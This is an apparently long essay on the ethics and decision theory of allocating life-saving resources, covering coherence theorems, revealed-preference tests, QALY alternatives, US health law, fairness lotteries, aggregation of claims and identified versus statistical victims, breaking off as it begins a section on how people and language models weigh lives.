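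It is easy to confuse the claim that Robert's choices fit some consistent ranking of outcomes with the claim that they fit a ranking in which each life in a group always adds the same amount. On a convex set, both claims hold for an undominated plan, because even if Robert's rate changes with the numbers, a supporting line gives a fixed rate that would have led him to the same plan. That fixed rate may not fit his next decision.

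An exchange rate that falls from seven old people per child to one is hard to defend if the children are alike, since the third child has as much to lose as the second. A gentler decline is more plausible, because someone may believe that each group should get a reasonable share of the hospital's help, and so care less about saving another child when most of the money already goes to children.

### Replacing half a swap with a coin toss

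Robert could also use a lottery if the projects can't be divided. Suppose he tosses a coin and does the surgery swap if it lands heads and neither swap if it lands tails. On average, he saves one more child and four fewer old people, as if he had done half the swap. This is better on average than doing both swaps.

Nisan Stiennon generalised this idea in *A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which he credits the theorem to Stuart Armstrong. He wanted to give people who don't already maximise a utility function a reason to start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes people who satisfy certain conditions, he writes, but it doesn't say anything about anyone else. His argument has three steps:

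1. Someone lists everything they care about and measures each item with a number. When only one item is at stake, they want its expected value to be as high as possible.
2. They choose a policy, which is a plan for how to act after anything they might observe. Each policy gives every item on the list an expected value.
3. They can pick between any two policies at random. The expected values then lie between those of the two policies, in proportion to the probabilities, so the set of achievable expected values is convex.

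The supporting-line theorem implies that every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of the items, with non-negative weights. So if someone's policy doesn't maximise any such sum, they could switch to another policy and expect more of at least one thing they care about and no less of the others.

The coin toss deals with indivisible projects, but only for people who care about expected numbers. If the coin lands heads, Robert saves one more child but two fewer old people than if he had done both swaps. If it lands tails, he saves six more old people but one fewer child. Neither result dominates doing both swaps, although the average of the two does. The Robert whose exchange rate changes with the numbers would refuse the coin toss, because he values either result at 18 and doing both swaps at 19.

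One commenter on Stiennon's post gave the more dramatic example of a person who can have either 1,000 units of food or water and none of the other, or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin between food and water gives an expected 500 units of each, but the person would survive for about a day, compared with more than a hundred days on 100 units of each. Stiennon answered that the theorem doesn't apply here, because a person with very little water doesn't simply want to maximise expected food. He is right, but then the theorem also doesn't apply to anyone who would rather save one child for certain than have an even chance of saving two or none.

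It also excludes people who value the lottery itself, such as those who would rather toss a coin for the last sweet than give it outright to Alice or Bob. For them, a random choice between two policies can be better than either policy, so its value doesn't lie between the values of the two. Stiennon agreed that his proof has to assume that people don't care how the random choice is made.

### Whose estimates count

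The expected number of lives saved depends on a person's beliefs. In an addendum, Stiennon accepted a point from Wei Dai and other commenters that a policy that seems better in every respect today may not have seemed better yesterday, when the person had different beliefs. He wasn't sure which beliefs the person should use.

The problem is more serious when several people decide together and disagree about the facts. Suppose a children's doctor and an old people's doctor share a fund. The fund can save 10 children or 12 old people if there is a flu epidemic this winter, and 12 children or 10 old people if there isn't. The children's doctor puts the chance of an epidemic at 80%, and her colleague puts it at 20%. They agree to spend the fund on children if there is an epidemic and on old people if there isn't.

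Each doctor expects this agreement to save eight of their own patients, compared with only 5.2 if they had tossed a coin for the whole fund. But an auditor who thinks an epidemic has a 50% chance would expect the agreement to save five children and five old people, and the opposite agreement to save six of each. By the auditor's estimates, the doctors are wasting lives. Yet neither doctor would accept the opposite agreement, because each would expect it to save only 2.4 of their own patients. The theorem applies once everyone accepts the same probabilities, but coherence alone doesn't determine whose probabilities those should be.

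### Different rates in different years

Commenters on Stiennon's post also objected that the weights can change with the options. A rule may choose an undominated plan every time, but the weights that justify each choice may differ.

For example, suppose an administrator always spends half of the budget on children and half on old people. In the first year, the whole budget could save 10 children or 10 old people, so he saves five of each. In the second year, a new treatment for old people allows the same budget to save 10 children or 40 old people, so he saves five children and 20 old people. If he can divide each year's money however he likes, neither year's plan is dominated on its own. But the first plan fits only an exchange rate of one old person per child, and the second fits only a rate of four.

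Over the two years, he saves 10 children and 25 old people. If he had spent the first year's budget on children and the second year's on old people, he would have saved 10 children and 40 old people. Fifteen people die because he used different rates, and he could have saved them without moving money from one year to the other.

Stiennon replied that people should choose one policy for all the situations they might face, weighting each situation by its likelihood. Judged this way, the half-and-half rule is dominated, which is a strong argument against it if the administrator cares only about the total number of people saved in each group. But he may think that old people who fall ill in the first year have a claim of their own, which he can't meet by saving other old people a year later. He then has four groups of patients instead of two, and he couldn't have saved more people in one group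 without saving fewer in another.

Another commenter pointed out that a dominated option can also be much better than an undominated one. Suppose Robert can save 100 children and nobody else, 99 children and 50 old people, or 98 children and 45 old people. The plan that saves 98 children is dominated, because he could have saved one more child and five more old people. The plan that saves 100 children is undominated, but most people would prefer to save 98 children and 45 old people.

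### Tests from consumer theory

Economists have tests for whether a shopper's purchases could reflect stable preferences. We can apply these tests to Robert by treating the people he saves as his purchases and the cost of saving one more person in each group as the price.

Suppose that in spring it costs $100,000 to save a child and $200,000 to save an old person, and Robert saves one child and two old people. In autumn the costs are reversed, and he saves two children and one old person. He spends $500,000 each time, but each plan would have cost only $400,000 in the other season. By swapping the plans, he could have saved the same number of people in each group for $200,000 less, enough to save another child in spring and another old person in autumn.

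The numbers come from an example about ordinary goods in Lanier, Polisson and Quah's *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2026). In their example, a trader buys each basket when it is cheap, sells it to the shopper when it is expensive, and keeps the difference. They call this a money pump.

Robert's choices break the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If he picks one plan when another would have cost no more, we infer that he considers his choice at least as good, and strictly better if the other would have cost less. GARP forbids any chain of these inferences that leads from a plan back to itself and includes a strict preference. Robert's chain has only two plans, since he reveals in spring that he prefers the first and in autumn that he prefers the second.

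The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only condition purchases have to meet. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that any list of purchases that satisfies GARP fits a utility function in which more of every good is better and further gains never count for more than earlier ones. GARP therefore allows Robert's exchange rates to change with the numbers, because it tests for a consistent ranking rather than fixed weights.

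Afriat's theorem has an equivalent form that makes it easier to compare with stricter tests. Let xₜ be the plan that Robert chose on occasion t and pₜ the prices he faced. His choices satisfy GARP if and only if we can find a value uₜ for each plan and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that, for any two occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The expression pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the extra money that plan xₛ would have cost on occasion t, and λₜ is the value of one more dollar on that occasion. So another plan can be better than the one Robert chose, but by no more than the value to him of the extra money it would have cost.

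A stricter test, cyclical monotonicity, requires λ to be the same on every occasion. If we then add up the inequalities for any rearrangement of the plans among the occasions, the values of the plans cancel out, which shows that no rearrangement can save money. Lanier and colleagues explain that this is the same as having no money pump.

Suppose Robert saves only old people. In spring it costs $10,000 to save one, and he saves 10. In autumn it costs $20,000, but he has a larger budget and saves 20. His choices satisfy GARP, because both are consistent with saving as many people as his budget allows. But they fail cyclical monotonicity. Saving 20 people in spring and 10 in autumn would have cost $400,000 instead of $500,000. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether he could have used the autumn money in spring. If he couldn't, he saved as many people as possible both times.

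Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, proved that the two models behind these tests explain the same purchases if the value of money can vary between purchases. He argued that this value is roughly constant in the short run, so empirical studies should use the stricter test instead of GARP. That is reasonable for a shopper who can save money from one week to the next, but less so for a hospital department that loses any money left unspent at the end of the year.

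Neither GARP nor cyclical monotonicity requires fixed weights between groups. Cyclical monotonicity keeps the value of a dollar constant, but Robert could still pay up to $700,000 to save one child and only $100,000 more to save a second. Fixed weights are stricter, since each child must add the same value however many others Robert saves. Yudkowsky's claim about relative values requires fixed weights, so passing either test wouldn't confirm it.

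Because lives are indivisible, someone can also violate GARP without wasting any. Adapting an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, suppose Robert has $300,000 a month. In one month it costs $300,000 to save a child and $200,000 to save an old person, and he saves a child. The next month the costs are reversed, and he saves an old person. This violates GARP because each time he chose the person who was more expensive to save. But he could save only one person each month, so his choices are what we might expect from someone who counts every life equally and considers the two options tied. He has wasted $200,000 but no lives, unless he could have put the money towards something else. Dziewulski and colleagues note that if he also cares about something he can buy in any quantity with the leftover money, maximising his utility will make him satisfy GARP.

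### Choices between civilians and soldiers

People mostly satisfy GARP when they make choices about others. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. They found that more than 98% of subjects made choices that fit a consistent set of preferences.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, ran a similar test with lives. They asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it was certain to win. The country could bomb civilians to make the enemy surrender sooner, which would save soldiers on both sides, fight only the opposing army, or, in most versions, choose something in between. Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, in which each civilian death saved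 between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged all 21 again after the researchers changed whether the civilians supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

Someone with fixed weights would almost always choose an extreme. If they valued one civilian as much as three soldiers, they would spare every civilian when each civilian death saved fewer than three soldiers and sacrifice all of them when it saved more. A compromise would be as good only if each death saved exactly three. But 71% of the subjects chose a compromise at least once, and those who did usually chose several.

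Most of these people were still consistent. Depending on the version of the story, between 71% and 78% of all subjects never broke GARP. Those figures are inflated by people who always chose the same extreme, which can't break GARP. Among people who compromised, between 58% and 64% never broke it. That is still high, given that simulated subjects who answered at random typically broke it 61 times.

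The researchers also fitted a utility function to the average answers. When the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, the function implies that one civilian counts as about 1.25 soldiers if equal numbers of each survive, but about 2.5 if four times as many soldiers as civilians survive. The average subject's exchange rate therefore changed with the numbers, as Robert's did when he valued a second child far more than a third.

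Guzmán and colleagues concluded that the mind has an unconscious system for weighing moral values against each other. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose rival theory attributes such judgments to a contest between emotion and reasoning, replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. The dispute is about how people reach their judgments, so the consistency of those judgments doesn't depend on who is right.

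Whether the compromises would waste lives depends on how many wars there are. One version offered a choice between 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers, and another between 4 million civilians and 7 million soldiers. Ignoring the rounding in the options, someone who spared half of each group in both versions would save 3 million civilians and 7 million soldiers. If both wars took place, saving all the soldiers in the first and all the civilians in the second would save another million civilians and just as many soldiers. But the subjects were judging different versions of a single war, so they couldn't make up for lives lost in one war by saving more in another.

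## Rules for saving lives that use no fixed weights

Most of the people who compromised between soldiers and civilians had no fixed exchange rate, but they still ranked the outcomes consistently. Philosophers and health economists have defended other rules that depart further from fixed weights. No set of weights on lives or life-years can reproduce these rules, and each rule violates some condition that a weighted total satisfies. Their defenders often know this and think we should give up the condition rather than the rule.

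### Equal value for every rescue

Many people believe that if two patients will soon die without treatment, saving either is equally good, however many years each would gain. This principle, equal value of life, fits John Harris's argument that anyone who wants to go on living loses everything by dying. *Equal Value of Life and the Pareto Principle* (Hasman and Østerdal, 2004) proved that equal value of life conflicts with the weak Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if everyone affected strictly prefers it.

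We can derive the conflict from a case with two patients. Suppose that the value of an outcome depends only on how long each patient lives, that both want to live as long as possible, and that transitivity applies to ties as well as to strict preferences.

| Outcome | Ann lives | Ben lives |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 years | 1 month |
| Q | 1 month | 5 years |
| R | 20 years | 2 months |

1. In one hospital, Ann and Ben each have a month to live without treatment. Saving Ann leads to P and saving Ben leads to Q. By equal value of life, P and Q are equally good.
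2. In another hospital, Ann has a month to live without treatment and Ben has two. A better drug would give Ann 20 years, so saving her leads to R, while saving Ben still leads to Q. R and Q are therefore equally good.
3. By transitivity, P and R are equally good. But Ann and Ben both live longer in R, so by the weak Pareto principle R is better.

An administrator whose goal is to maximise lives saved can accept step 3. He counts one rescue in each outcome, so his ranking is consistent, but he has to say that R is no improvement on P even though both patients would choose R. The conflict is a problem for anyone who thinks every rescue is equally valuable and also that it is better for people to live longer.

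Hasman and Østerdal found that a weaker principle that takes age into account has the same problem. If we require equal value only between people of the same age, for example, the proof still works. Its three steps don't depend on the patients' ages, so Ann and Ben could both be 40 and still differ in how long treatment would extend their lives.

One response is to relax transitivity to quasi-transitivity, which requires only strict preferences to be transitive. R can then be better than P even though Q is neither better nor worse than either of them, as in Taurek's view of David and the larger groups. However, someone who swaps freely between options they regard as tied could go from R to Q and then from Q to P, leaving both patients worse off. They can avoid this by remembering that they gave up R and refusing to end up with P. Their strict preferences never form a cycle, so any finite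 list of options includes at least one to which they prefer no other.

A supporter of equal value can also say that the principle is about what we owe to patients rather than how good the outcomes are. Ann and Ben have equal claims to rescue, so a doctor who must choose between them may not count the years each would gain. When a doctor chooses between two drugs for Ann alone, no claims compete, and she should get the drug that gives her 20 years. This position is reasonable, but a doctor who follows it is no longer maximising any total.

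### Social judgements about health

A related conflict arises when researchers ask the public how to value poor health. In a person trade-off, respondents might say that giving one more year of life to 1,500 people with a painful illness is as good as giving one more healthy year to 1,000 people. The researchers then count a year with the illness as 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, of a healthy year. *QALYs, person trade-offs, and the Pareto principle* (Østerdal, 2004) showed that this method violates the Pareto principle unless the figure matches the way patients themselves trade length of life against health.

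Suppose each patient thinks a year with the illness is worth half a healthy year. A health service can give everyone either six healthy years or ten years with the illness. Every patient prefers the six healthy years, because to them the ten years are worth five. But the health service counts the ten years as about 6.7 healthy ones, so it chooses the option nobody wants. The service goes wrong, even though its weight never changes, because it uses an answer about fairness between patients to measure how good each patient's life is.

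Østerdal's example shows how to keep the two judgements apart. If a patient gains t years at quality q, by the patient's own estimate, we can value the gain at

(q × t)^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

We then add up these values across patients. A low α gives more weight to the first few years that each person gains. To fit both the public's answer and the patients' own value of one half, α must satisfy 1,000 = 1,500 × (½)^α, so α is about 0.58. The total now ranks the six healthy years above the ten with the illness.

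The formula also offers a compromise to people drawn to equal value of life, who lose very little by accepting a small difference between longer and shorter rescues. When α is 0.1, saving someone for 20 years counts for only about 7% more than saving someone for 10. Lowering α brings the two as close to equal as we like, but the longer rescue always counts for more, so the total respects both transitivity and the Pareto principle. A life-year has no fixed value under the formula, because each extra year adds less than the one before.

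### Two measures meant to protect disabled patients

Counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) gives less value to extending a disabled patient's life than to extending a healthy patient's life by the same amount, which many people find offensive. Ten more years for a healthy patient count as 10 QALYs, but ten more years for a patient with a permanent disability that researchers rate at 0.5 count as only 5. Health economists have proposed two measures that avoid this.

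Equal value of life-years gained (evLYG) counts every added year equally, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, uses it. For the years a patient would have lived on the current treatment, evLYG counts quality in the usual way. For years beyond that, it uses the same high quality for everyone, so it leaves out any improvement in health during the added years. *Health Years in Total* (Basu, Carlson and Veenstra, 2020) proposed a measure of the same name (HYT), partly to fix this. HYT counts years of life and quality of life separately and adds them instead of multiplying them.

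*Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total and Equal Value of Life-Years Gained* (Paulden, Sampson and colleagues, 2024) found that both measures can produce inconsistent decisions. With evLYG, the ranking of treatments depends on which treatment patients already receive. Suppose treatment X gives 5 years at quality 0.5, Y gives 10 years at 0.8, and Z gives 14 years at 0.5. For simplicity, each added year counts as a year in full health.

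| Current treatment | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| Y | 2.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Z | 2.5 | 8 | 7 |

If Y is the current treatment, Z scores 10 × 0.5 for the years that patients would have had anyway and 4 for the added ones, a total of 9, so the health service switches to Z. Once Z is the current treatment, none of its 14 years counts as added, so it scores only 7 and Y looks better. The health service switches back, and Z looks better again. These figures follow the pattern described in a summary of the paper published by ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, where Z is preferred when it is introduced but a reassessment then favours Y. Each switch costs money, as in the loop of pizza trades, and patients end up with the treatment they began with.

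The gains are not additive either. By the table, moving from X to Y gains 6.5 and from Y to Z gains 1, a total of 7.5, but moving directly from X to Z gains 9. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* traces this failure in both measures to comparisons made at times when the standard treatment differs. The failure has the same form as a violation of the product rule, with addition in place of multiplication.

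HYT has a different fault. It counts quality of life over the longest period that any available treatment would keep the patient alive, including years when the patient would be dead under the treatment being scored. Adding a treatment that keeps the patient alive longer than any of the others therefore extends the period used to score them all.

| Treatment | Years of life | Quality | HYT if only A and B exist | HYT once C exists |
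|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.7 | 17 | 20.5 |
| B | 8 | 0.85 | 16.5 | 20.75 |
| C | 15 | 0.1 | – | 16.5 |

With only A and B available, the period is 10 years, so A scores 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17, ahead of B. Adding C extends the period to 15 years, which puts B ahead of A because B has the higher quality, even though C is by far the worst of the three and no patient should receive it. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. QALYs rank A slightly above B, at 7 against 6.8, whether or not C is available.

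A letter in the same journal, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences* (2024), grants that HYT can violate the condition but denies that a measure for public decisions has to satisfy it. Its first argument is that the same condition is central to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. The letter suggests that if we insisted on the condition, we would have to doubt all cost-effectiveness analysis. This argument is weak because Arrow's theorem is about methods that use only the order in which each person ranks the options, whereas QALYs and HYT both start from numbers treated as comparable between people. With such numbers it is easy to satisfy the condition, as QALYs do.

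The letter's second argument is better. It cites surveys in which people valued a longer life more than better health even when both produced the same gain in QALYs, and other work that casts doubt on whether people multiply length by quality at all. These findings are a good reason to look for an alternative to the QALY, but not to let treatment C affect the choice between A and B. C would make no difference if a measure added length and quality over a fixed period of, say, 15 years. Such a measure would still credit patients with good health in years when they are dead, which Paulden and colleagues consider another fault of HYT.

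They advise decision-makers to avoid both measures. According to ISPOR's summary, they prefer QALYs with equity weights, which give more weight to health gains for some groups of patients. This could address the original complaint without a moving baseline. Someone would have to choose the weights openly, and the summary acknowledges that this is hard to do well.

It is less clear how often evLYG changes a real decision. Healthcare Economist (2023), a blog, reports that when ICER assessed 32 treatments with both measures, evLYG gave a larger gain than QALYs for 66% of them and the same gain for the rest. On average the gain was 16% larger. That difference could move a drug across a price threshold, but it is much smaller than the factor of two in the example of the disabled patient.

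### American law on health measures

In the United States, Congress has banned some uses of these measures without choosing a replacement. Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026), an opinion article by former members of Congress from both parties, says that a 2010 law barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions. The article objects that Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and the veterans' health service can still use them.

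The House passed a wider ban in 2024, but it did not become law. A new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the ban to every federal health programme and to the states that help run them, starting in January 2027. In June 2026, Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, showed no action since the House sent it to two committees a year earlier.

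A similar restriction already applies to the drug prices that Medicare negotiates. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 forbids the government to use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of someone elderly, disabled or terminally ill as less valuable than extending the life of someone who is not. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has so far run the negotiations through annual guidance. In June 2026 it proposed permanent regulations in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program and Medicare Prescription Drug Benefit Program* (2026). These would apply to prices from 2029 onwards, when up to 20 more drugs can enter the programme each year. CMS took comments until August and planned to publish the final version in the autumn.

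The 2022 law could mean that each added year must count equally, and evLYG would then comply. It could also mean that each extended life must count equally, which would make even a plain count of life-years suspect, because such a count favours the young. The second interpretation is close to equal value of life, so officials who followed it exactly would face the conflict between Ann's and Ben's outcomes P and R.

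### Tossing a coin for a kidney

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, with the same need and prospects. Giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. Many people nevertheless think the hospital should toss a coin, and that this is better than giving the kidney to either of them outright.

The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that this preference for a coin toss violates the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on gambles. Under this axiom, if two outcomes are equally good, replacing one with the other in a lottery can't make the lottery better or worse. A lottery that gives Ben the kidney on both heads and tails is the same as giving it to him outright. Giving it to Ann on heads instead doesn't improve the lottery, because her having the kidney is exactly as good as Ben's having it. The coin toss is therefore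 no better than giving Ben the kidney.

Diamond concluded that the axiom is wrong for decisions about how to treat several people. He was responding to John Harsanyi, who had used it to argue that society should maximise a sum of everyone's utilities. Whatever weights such a sum uses, a coin toss can never score higher than the better of its two results.

In 1989, another economist, Mark Machina, described a problem for anyone with Diamond's preference. A mother with one treat and two children tosses a coin, and her daughter wins. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, which is what she is about to do. If she agreed, she would have to toss again after every result, and neither child would get the treat. Machina thought she could answer that her son has already had his chance. A hospital can say the same to Ben, provided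 it takes past tosses into account when deciding what to do next.

The philosopher John Broome replied differently to Diamond in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He agreed that the coin toss is better but denied that it violates the axiom. If the hospital gives Ann the kidney without a toss, Ben dies and is also treated unfairly, because his claim was as strong as hers and he got no chance. If Ann wins a fair toss, Ben dies but isn't treated unfairly in that way. Diamond's argument works only if we treat these two outcomes as the same by describing both as "Ann gets the kidney".

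Suppose a life counts as 1 and unfairness to the loser subtracts 0.1. Giving the kidney to Ann is then worth 0.9, and the toss is worth 1 whoever wins. The administrator is again maximising an expected total, now one that includes fairness.

Putting a number on fairness also lets us compare it with lives saved. Suppose that Ann has an 80% chance of surviving with the kidney and Ben has 70%. If Ben still has a claim to an equal chance, giving the kidney to Ann is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 after the deduction for unfairness. A coin toss is worth 0.75, so the administrator gives up one twentieth of an expected life for fairness. If Ben's chance were only 50%, the toss would be worth 0.65 and Ann should get the kidney. When groups of different sizes need help, the loss in expected lives grows quickly. Taurek's toss between David and the five saves three people on average instead of five. A lottery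 that gives each group a chance in proportion to its size would save about 4.3.

Broome's reply works for anyone who thinks unfairness is bad in itself, even if Ben never finds out how the hospital chose. It would not help someone who liked lotteries for no reason. It also doesn't suit people who think fairness limits how we may pursue good outcomes. They can keep Diamond's conclusion and reject the axiom, and they waste nothing as long as they don't toss the coin twice.

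### Small claims against a life

Parfit allowed that someone might save one person from agony before saving any number of people from a minor pain. Many people would go further and say that no number of broken fingers could justify leaving someone to die. Yet most of them would let one person die to save a large enough number from losing an arm. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) proposes a rule that fits both judgements. Under this rule, we satisfy the greatest total of people's claims, but count a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.

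He bases the cut-off on which harms a person could reasonably refuse to suffer to save a stranger's life. Losing an arm is such a harm and breaking a finger isn't, so a threatened arm can compete with a life but a threatened finger can't.

For example, suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to keep an arm 20, and a claim to avoid a broken finger 2, and that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. A doctor can save one person's life, save ten people's arms, or prevent 200 people from each breaking a finger.

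| Choice | What counts | What the doctor saves |
|---|---|---|
| Life or arms | 100 against 200 | Arms |
| Arms or fingers | 200 against 400 | Fingers |
| Life or fingers | 100 against nothing | Life |
| Life, arms or fingers | 100, 200 and nothing | Arms |

The first three rows form a cycle, so no fixed weights fit them. The fourth row shows how Voorhoeve avoids cycling. When all three options are available, the doctor excludes the fingers because they compete with a life, and she saves the arms. But her choice between arms and fingers then depends on which other options are available. She saves the fingers when those are the only two options, but saves the arms when someone is also dying, even though she lets that person die.

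This looks like the fault in HYT, where treatment C reversed the ranking of A and B. The defence is better here because the dying person has a claim, and the doctor has to be able to justify turning it down. Nobody had a claim to treatment C, so its existence gave no information about what patients needed. Voorhoeve accepted that his view violates the usual consistency condition but argued that the violation is reasonable, because which claims matter depends on which claims compete.

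The cycle doesn't easily lead to waste either. A doctor could pay a little each time to switch from arms to fingers, from fingers to the life, and from the life back to arms only if all three options stayed open. A doctor who knew they would stay open would use the fourth row and stay with the arms.

Joe Horton raised a more serious problem in *Always Aggregate* (2018). He argued that any rule that sometimes adds small claims and sometimes ignores them must produce one of two strange results when groups contain people with different claims. The doctor's numbers can illustrate both.

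When only the ten arms and the 200 fingers are at stake, the doctor saves the fingers. Now suppose that one person facing total paralysis, with a claim of 90, joins the people who may lose an arm, and that two people facing death join those who may break a finger. Broken fingers don't count against a claim of 90, so the totals are now 290 for the first group and 200 for the second. The doctor switches to the first group, even though the second gained more people, and people with stronger claims.

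A natural repair is to cancel equal claims on the two sides first and compare only what is left. With two deaths against one case of paralysis, this would help the second group. But it leads to Horton's other result. Suppose that in two separate choices, the doctor saves Ann's life instead of 200 fingers, and ten arms instead of Ben's life. The choices are then combined, so that she can save either Ann and the ten arms or Ben and the 200 fingers. Ann's claim cancels Ben's, which leaves 200 for the arms against 400 for the fingers, so she saves Ben and the fingers. Combining the choices reverses her decision, even though Ann and the arms each had the stronger case when the choices were separate.

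Horton concluded that we should always add up claims, however small. On the numbers above, 51 broken fingers would then outweigh a life. Giving a broken finger a lower strength could make that number much higher, but not infinite. Defenders of the cut-off can reply that it is harder to believe that any number of broken fingers outweighs a life than to believe either of Horton's results. They can accept the first result by arguing that a new claim changes what the others compete with, as the dying patient's did in the fourth row of the table.

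The disagreement is about which implausible result to accept, and coherence can't settle it. Neither of Horton's results is a dominated choice, since each plan saves some people the other doesn't help. But the results show that a hospital using the cut-off would have to decide carefully which patients to consider together, because grouping cases differently can change who gets treatment.

The cut-off also gives different answers before and after people know who is in danger. Suppose that each of 1,000 people will break a finger and that one of them, nobody knows who, will also die. A doctor can prevent either the death or all the broken fingers. Each person's claim to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death has a strength of 100/1,000, or 0.1, while their claim to avoid a broken finger has a strength of 2. All 1,000 would therefore choose to prevent the broken fingers. Once they learn who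 will die, the cut-off requires the doctor to save that person instead.

### Known and unknown victims

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send plenty of money for a sick little girl's operation, but hardly anyone will be moved by a report that a tax shortfall will slightly increase preventable deaths at local hospitals. The girl is an identified victim, and the hospital patients are statistical victims. Robert also has to choose between identified and statistical victims, since he knows Johnny's name but not those of the hundred patients the nurses' training would save.

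If a rule gives identified victims more weight, a person's weight can change within hours, because someone who was unidentified can become identified. Consider a mining company with 1,000 workers and a million dollars to spend on safety. New equipment would cut each miner's risk of dying this year from 1% to 0.5%, saving about five lives. The money could instead pay for a rescue team. The managers know that a tunnel will trap one miner, who will die without the team, and that every miner is equally likely to be trapped.

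In the morning, the equipment would reduce each miner's risk of death by five in a thousand, and the rescue team would reduce it by one in a thousand. All 1,000 miners prefer the equipment, and the company orders it. In the afternoon, a miner called Carlos gets trapped in the tunnel. If the company now gives priority to identified victims, it cancels the order and pays for the rescue. About four more people will die than under the original plan, and the company will have paid any cancellation fee for nothing. It could have foreseen all of this except which miner would be trapped.

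The company's rule thus conflicts with the Pareto principle applied to people's prospects, since the company always replaces a plan that every miner preferred with one that nobody wanted. The rule also makes the company's plans inconsistent over time. If the company had given each life a fixed weight, it would have favoured the equipment both in the morning and in the afternoon.

Contractualists such as Scanlon have a principled defence of the rescue. On their view, an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people can't combine their objections. Carlos can object that he will almost certainly die, while each of the others can object only to an extra risk of half a per cent. Carlos has by far the strongest objection, so the company should rescue him.

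Johann Frick defended this way of assessing risks in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where he discussed a similar case of a trapped miner. He argued that we should justify our actions to each person in terms of their prospects at the time we act. On this view, the company's change of plan is no more irrational than a doctor's change of treatment after a test result, because Carlos had the same prospects as everyone else in the morning but not by the afternoon. Frick allowed that the number of deaths can also matter morally, so a contractualist of his kind need not rescue Carlos if doing so would lead to enough other deaths.

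Suppose a sealed envelope contains the names of the five miners who will die without the equipment. If the company opened it, five people would each have an objection as strong as Carlos's, and by the tie-breaking argument that Scanlon accepts, the company should then save the five. This is true whichever names are inside, so the managers already know what they would decide after reading them. On this defence, however, they should rescue Carlos as long as the envelope stays closed. They would be letting five people die because they hadn't read a list, even though the particular names on it couldn't affect their decision.

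Contractualists can answer that real risks seldom come with such an envelope. Often no fact yet determines who will die, and no one can truthfully tell any of the other miners that they face more than a small risk. This reply limits the objection, but it also makes the priority for Carlos depend on whether it is already settled who will die, which seems irrelevant to how much the company should spend on him.

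Economists can give Carlos some priority and still add up risks. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2012) compares several ways of valuing lower risks, including two versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The ex ante version applies to people's prospects before the outcome is known, and the ex post version applies to how their lives turn out.

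Suppose that an ex ante prioritarian values each miner's chance of survival, p, at p^0.1. Carlos's chance rises from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to the total. Each of the others goes from 0.99 to 0.995, which adds about 0.0005, or 0.5 for all 999 of them. The ex ante prioritarian would therefore rescue Carlos, but would buy the equipment if there were 3,000 other miners. An ex post prioritarian would treat Carlos's death as no worse than the death of any other miner who had had a similar life, and would buy the equipment. Unlike the ex ante rule, the ex post rule keeps the company's plans consistent, but it may reject a gamble that every miner would accept.

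The company could avoid changing its mind by making a binding promise in the morning to buy the equipment. Every miner, including Carlos, would vote for that promise, and the managers could remind him of this when they turned him down. Robert can't say the same to Johnny. A hospital may adopt its policy before most of its patients fall ill, but Johnny, who is five and has had a failing liver since birth, never faced the same risks as everyone else and would never have preferred the nurses' training.

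## Exchange rates measured in people and in language models

Robert's exchange rates are fictional, but researchers have measured real ones by asking members of the public to choose between programmes that would save different groups of people. More recently, they have given similar choices to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most people weight the young more heavily than the old, but few state rates that satisfy the product rule.

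### How the public weighs age

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, put such choices to about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. One question described two pollution programmes that cost the same, of which the government could afford only one. Programme A would save 100 people now, and programme B would save 200 people 25 years later. A follow-up question made B more attractive to people who had rejected it and less attractive to people who had chosen it. The researchers varied the numbers across households and estimated the ratio at which half the public would choose each programme.

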